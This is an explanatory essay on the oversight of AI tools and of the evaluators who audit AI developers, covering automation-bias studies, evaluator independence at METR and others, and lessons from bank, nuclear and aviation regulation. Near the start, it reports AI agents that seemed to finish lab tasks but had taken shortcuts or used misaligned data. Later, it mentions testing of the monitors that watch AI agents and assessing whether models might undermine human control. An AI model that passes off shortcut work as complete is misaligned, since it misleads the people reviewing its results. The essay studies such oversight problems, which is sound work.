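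Their study, published by the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test whether AI agents can do ordinary laboratory tasks, such as running an analysis or plotting a graph, in a way that scientists would accept. The team sets repeatable tasks, lets the agents run, and reviews the outputs and logs. Sometimes an agent seemed to have finished a task, but the team found on closer review that the agent had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Unlike a busy doctor, these reviewers were experts whose job was to look for such problems.

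Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components. The doctor with the warfarin letter has only one of them in full.

| Component | What the user needs | The doctor signing the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An adequate understanding of the system's abilities and limits | Does not know that the tool ignores the dosing form |
| Observation | A sufficient view of what the system does | Sees the draft, but not which records the tool read |
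| Control | A meaningful way to direct the system's behaviour | Can edit this letter, but cannot change the tool |
| Timely intervention | A chance to act before a failure does harm | Can correct the letter before signing it |

According to Passi and Singh, organisations often make users responsible for catching failures without giving them the authority or resources to do it, and users are then blamed for decisions that other people made. An agent that is nearly always right may also be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users relax.

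The laboratory studies agents professionally, so the fieldwork can't show how often users fail in ordinary workplaces. It is better evidence of how much work a proper check takes.

Developers who build products on other companies' models have related problems. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 of these developers, surveyed 86, and compared their concerns with 874 cases from the AI Incident Database. Most were well aware that AI could fail, but their precautions were often inadequate, especially when they were preparing a project and choosing a model. Precautions also varied greatly because the developers had little concrete guidance. Poor model documentation added to the difficulty. The study left out safety-critical fields, where rules already require more, so its findings may not apply to makers of hospital software.

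### Accepting the machine's answer

People also tend to trust automated advice more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

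Warfarin left out of a letter is like the event the aid failed to report. A doctor reading a fluent draft may check only whether the drugs on it are correct, without asking which drugs the patient takes, a question they would have to answer if they wrote the letter from scratch.

Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for the least experienced and 46% for the most experienced. The fall among the most experienced is large enough to take seriously, even though radiologists may be more careful when a real patient is waiting for the result.

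An explanation from the system may not help much either. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 clinicians on short case descriptions. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also showed which parts of an X-ray had influenced it, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement.

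### Training, time and authority

Supporters of local oversight can reply that these people lacked training, time or a reason to doubt the machine, and that an employer can supply all of these. Some experiments support this reply. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer such errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who had seen an aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely.

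Passi and Singh also recommend that deployers assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise for it, require access to incident records, and add review above the individual user. They expect the companies that build agents to provide usable controls and make it easier to trace a result to the steps behind it.

A hospital can give its pharmacists the authority to suspend a tool by changing a policy, but finding time for staff to check the tool's work is harder. Suppose a tool saves six minutes on each of 10,000 letters a year, or 1,000 hours in total, and a thorough check against the full record takes four minutes. Checking every letter would take 667 hours. Checking one in ten would take only 67 hours and would probably expose a recurring fault, but it would miss most one-off errors. If a thorough check took seven minutes, checking every letter would take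 more time than the tool saved, and the hospital would be better off without it.

Training is also limited to failures that somebody already knows about. A course on AI mistakes might cover invented drugs but omit the dosing form. The hospital would still need the developer to list the records that the tool reads.

The experiments are therefore a strong argument against making the individual user the main safeguard, but a much weaker one against giving that role to the organisation, which can assign the checking to someone other than the person whose time the tool is meant to save.

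### Why an organisation might keep quiet

An organisation that finds a fault may not report it. A hospital may fear that a patient's lawyer will use its findings about the missing warfarin against it. It might also worry about its reputation, since patients would hear about its faulty letters while hospitals that never checked their letters would appear safe.

Fear of liability for disclosing errors may exceed the actual risk. The University of Michigan Health System adopted a policy of telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison group, so other changes in the law or in medicine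 could explain part of the fall, but the policy did not bring the surge in claims that a cautious lawyer might predict.

Overseers may also stay silent because they depend on a supplier. *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (Koppel and Kreda, 2009) described American contracts that made hospitals and clinicians liable for errors even when the supplier's software had caused them. Some contracts also restricted what customers could disclose about faults. Congress responded with the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which bars developers of certified health records software from restricting communication about matters such as safety and usability. The law removes a contractual obstacle, but a hospital that needs its supplier's help every week may still complain only in private.

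The University of Michigan's health system published the poor results of Epic's sepsis model. Researchers there advance their careers by publishing. A small hospital doesn't offer its staff a similar reward and has fewer people who could do such a study.

Employees who speak up on their own take a greater risk. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and were publicly named, 82% reported that they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties substantially changed. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. In healthcare, the law often gives people who report fraud a share of the public money recovered. Fraud is easier to recognise as wrongdoing than an AI tool's poor performance, but the gap between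 industries suggests that the law can offset part of the pressure to stay silent.

### Evaluators who depend on their hosts

Outside evaluators do not work for the company they assess, which should make them freer to judge it. Anthropic holds that they should own no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a newsletter essay published the month before METR's arrangement with Anthropic began, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent in this sense.

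METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest.

The ties result partly from the expertise the work requires. METR has to compete with the leading developers for staff, as Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. Few people can follow the records of a large training run, and many of them probably have friends at a company that conducts one. An evaluator with no connection to the industry would be more independent but might not understand what it was examining.

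Gyges also doubts that METR, with about 35 employees, could keep track of a company with thousands. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates* page, so it may be able to grow, though finding qualified people may take longer than raising the money.

Evaluators disagree about which money is acceptable. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses the companies' models free of charge. Gyges regards this free use as payment in kind. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant, which METR received through a programme at the research organisation RAND, back to a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that the funder meant the money for METR. This indirect link seems less worrying than METR's everyday need for access to the companies' models, which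 no other donor can supply.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows donations from developers' employees but requires the organisation to publish the share of its revenue that they provide. In 2025, Anthropic employees provided 32% and OpenAI employees 6%, with no restrictions on how Transluce could use the money. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, so a sceptic might worry as much that it will be too harsh on a rival of Anthropic as that it will be too lenient. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes a different view, that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, subject to a conflict-of-interest policy.

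The hardest objection to answer is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. This possibility can matter even if a company never threatens it. In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that any of the four could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and that METR's need for good working relationships influenced this rule and how rarely it contested redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the report. But a fact that seems marginal to a report's conclusions could still matter to a regulator or a customer.

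Evaluators have gained more freedom. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and that this work should not be called an audit. By autumn 2026, METR could publish without Anthropic's approval, and it publicly disagreed with the company about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning level. A METR employee had also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its AI agents, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises exposed new weaknesses.

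Gyges's claim that METR cannot be a meaningful check is therefore too strong, though nobody can tell what an evaluator with less to lose would have published. METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of AI models, and the developer was involved in 12 of them. The other three cover models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so an evaluator can test them without keeping the developer's goodwill, although it will learn nothing about what happens inside the company.

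Overseers who are free to judge a system also need a reliable way to do it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra argues that the underlying evidence should be public so that other people can check the evaluator's judgment. Anthropic's redactions prevented people from checking METR's assessment of the company's research speed in this way. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

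Critics of OpenAI's arrangements are mainly concerned about the evaluators' contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

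OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. It also said that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That may happen, but the approval rule is badly suited to uncovering the facts that evaluators most need. An engineer who knows that a team ignored an alarm may not be on the list, and would have to tell the employer that they want to speak to evaluators before they could say anything useful.

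Mowshowitz, another critic of the terms, gives OpenAI credit for letting evaluators in without being forced to. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying one of the four evaluators, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator will find it harder to criticise a company that might one day buy it.

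### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees feeling able to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

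The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to NPR, Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

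Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect confidential information, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while trying to help an evaluator. An outsider could not decide between them without seeing the messages, the policy, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful. Suppose an engineer believes there is a 2% chance of being fired for speaking frankly to an evaluator. The engineer gains nothing personally from speaking and could lose a very well-paid job, so even this small chance may be enough to keep them quiet. A written rule stating what employees may tell evaluators, with an outside body to hear disputes, would protect the engineer better than general encouragement to be open.

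### Bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and Boeing

Older industries have long placed overseers close to the work, where some have become too deferential. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew on interviews with Fed staff, who described examiners deferring to the banks they supervised. One staff member reported seeing this "capture" set in within three weeks on the job.

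Staff also told Beim that they were afraid to contradict their superiors at the Fed and that the search for consensus weakened their findings. Moving examiners out of the banks would not have fixed either problem.

An earlier dispute at the New York Fed had some of the same features as the one at OpenAI. Carmen Segarra, whom the Fed had assigned to Goldman Sachs, concluded that the bank lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She claimed that her superiors pressed her to change that conclusion and dismissed her in 2012 for refusing. The Fed denied that the dismissal had anything to do with her finding. A court later threw out her lawsuit, partly because the guidance at issue was not a binding law or regulation.

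The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants and requires the owner to give them office space and the same immediate access as regular plant employees. This arrangement is close to what Anthropic offers METR, except that the plant owner cannot withdraw it. The commission has also long limited inspectors' time at one plant, usually to seven years, to keep them from growing too close to the staff.

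These rules did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The commission had resident inspectors at the plant and had already suspected that reactors of this type might have cracks, but it had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision. The resident inspectors had missed the damage, but their superiors, who worked nowhere near the plant, had made the decision to wait.

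The FAA, the American aviation regulator, let Boeing employees carry out many of its safety checks on Boeing's aircraft. These employees knew the designs better than the regulator's own staff, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. Flight-control software repeatedly pushed down the noses of two 737 MAX aircraft before they crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by a US House committee, found cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of a safety problem and did not tell the regulator. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees in this role who responded had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Independent inspectors might not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, but the people with the best knowledge had strong reasons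 not to share it. The same danger arises when an AI developer or a hospital checks its own system. Congress later gave the FAA more control over which employees could act for it and prohibited companies from interfering with their work.

### Rotation, outside pay, legal powers and publication

Of the usual safeguards for overseers, changing who pays them has the best evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly placed some factories under a different system. The new system assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, checked some of their readings, and later paid them more for accuracy. Auditors under this system were about 80% less likely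 to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of the money alone mattered. It is still good support for a common fund that assigns evaluators to AI developers, so that a company cannot choose a lenient evaluator or drop a harsh one. Checking the evaluators' accuracy would be harder than in the experiment, because judging whether a model might deceive its developer is far harder than measuring smoke from a chimney.

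*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines almost 17,000 audits of factories' working conditions. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory's owner paid for the audit, when they had audited the same factory before, and when they had less training. Factories may have improved between visits, which could explain part of the drop in violations on repeat audits, so the case for rotating auditors is weaker than the case for having someone other than the owner pay them.

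Rotation also loses knowledge that inspectors took time to acquire. The table uses invented figures for an inspector who understands more each year but becomes less willing to report unwelcome findings.

| Year on site | Share of faults the inspector finds | Share of those the inspector reports | Share of all faults reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| 2 | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| 3 | 75% | 80% | 60% |
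| 4 | 80% | 65% | 52% |
| 5 | 80% | 50% | 40% |

The average is 46% over a two-year posting, 51% over four years, and about 49% over five, so four years is the best length here. Shorter postings would become more attractive if the previous inspector's notes let a newcomer start with the knowledge an inspector would normally have in the second year. Nobody has measured these rates for AI evaluators. METR began its employee-like access at Anthropic less than two months before December 2026, so familiarity has had little time to develop.

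Legal powers solve the problem of revocable access, but officials may not use them. American state and federal regulators both have such powers, and they take turns examining some banks on a fixed schedule, so their judgments can be compared fairly. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and the study found no sign that they were hoping for jobs at the banks. Two evaluation organisations could similarly take turns examining one AI developer, and the public could compare their findings.

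The evidence for a right to publish is mostly individual cases. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning level on November 5, 2026. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It attributed this to expectations about future models rather than observations of current ones, so it is unclear whether METR's report influenced the decision. The report still let investors and customers compare the two judgments. A right to publish is also easy to grant, and it makes other pressures on an evaluator easier to detect, as METR's account of its own compromises did.

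### Experiments that could settle the disagreement

Researchers could measure ability and freedom separately by planting faults whose number they know. Suppose 60 hospitals use the same discharge-summary tool, and the researchers add ten harmless-looking omissions to each hospital's drafts over three months. A separate pharmacist who knows about every planted omission corrects it before the letter goes out, so no patient is at risk. The hospitals fall at random into three groups of 20:

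- Staff in one group work as usual.
- Another group has a trained reviewer with protected time and the authority to suspend the tool.
- Outside reviewers visit the remaining hospitals, with the same training and time.

Each group would see 200 planted omissions. If staff working as usual caught 60 and the hospitals' own trained reviewers caught 150, the main problem would be a lack of training, time and authority, which hospitals can supply. If the trained reviewers caught only 70, supporters of local oversight could no longer argue this. Comparing the hospitals' trained reviewers with the outside reviewers would show how much local knowledge matters when training and time are equal.

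To test whether overseers are free to report what they see, the researchers would afterwards ask everyone in confidence which omissions they had noticed, and compare the answers with what each hospital had reported to the developer and the authorities. If people at a hospital had noticed eight omissions but the hospital had reported only two, it would have a problem with incentives. The researchers could also give half of the hospitals legal protection for their reports, to see whether those hospitals reported more of the omissions their people noticed.

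A common fund could pay two teams of evaluators to examine the same safety claim inside an AI developer, one that had worked there for a year and one that had just arrived. Both would give their full findings to a body with the right to see unredacted evidence, such as a regulator. If the resident team found more and reported it as frankly as the newcomers, long postings would be worth their risks. If it told that body more than the newcomers did but published less, resident evaluators would need stronger protection from the company before anyone relied on their public reports.
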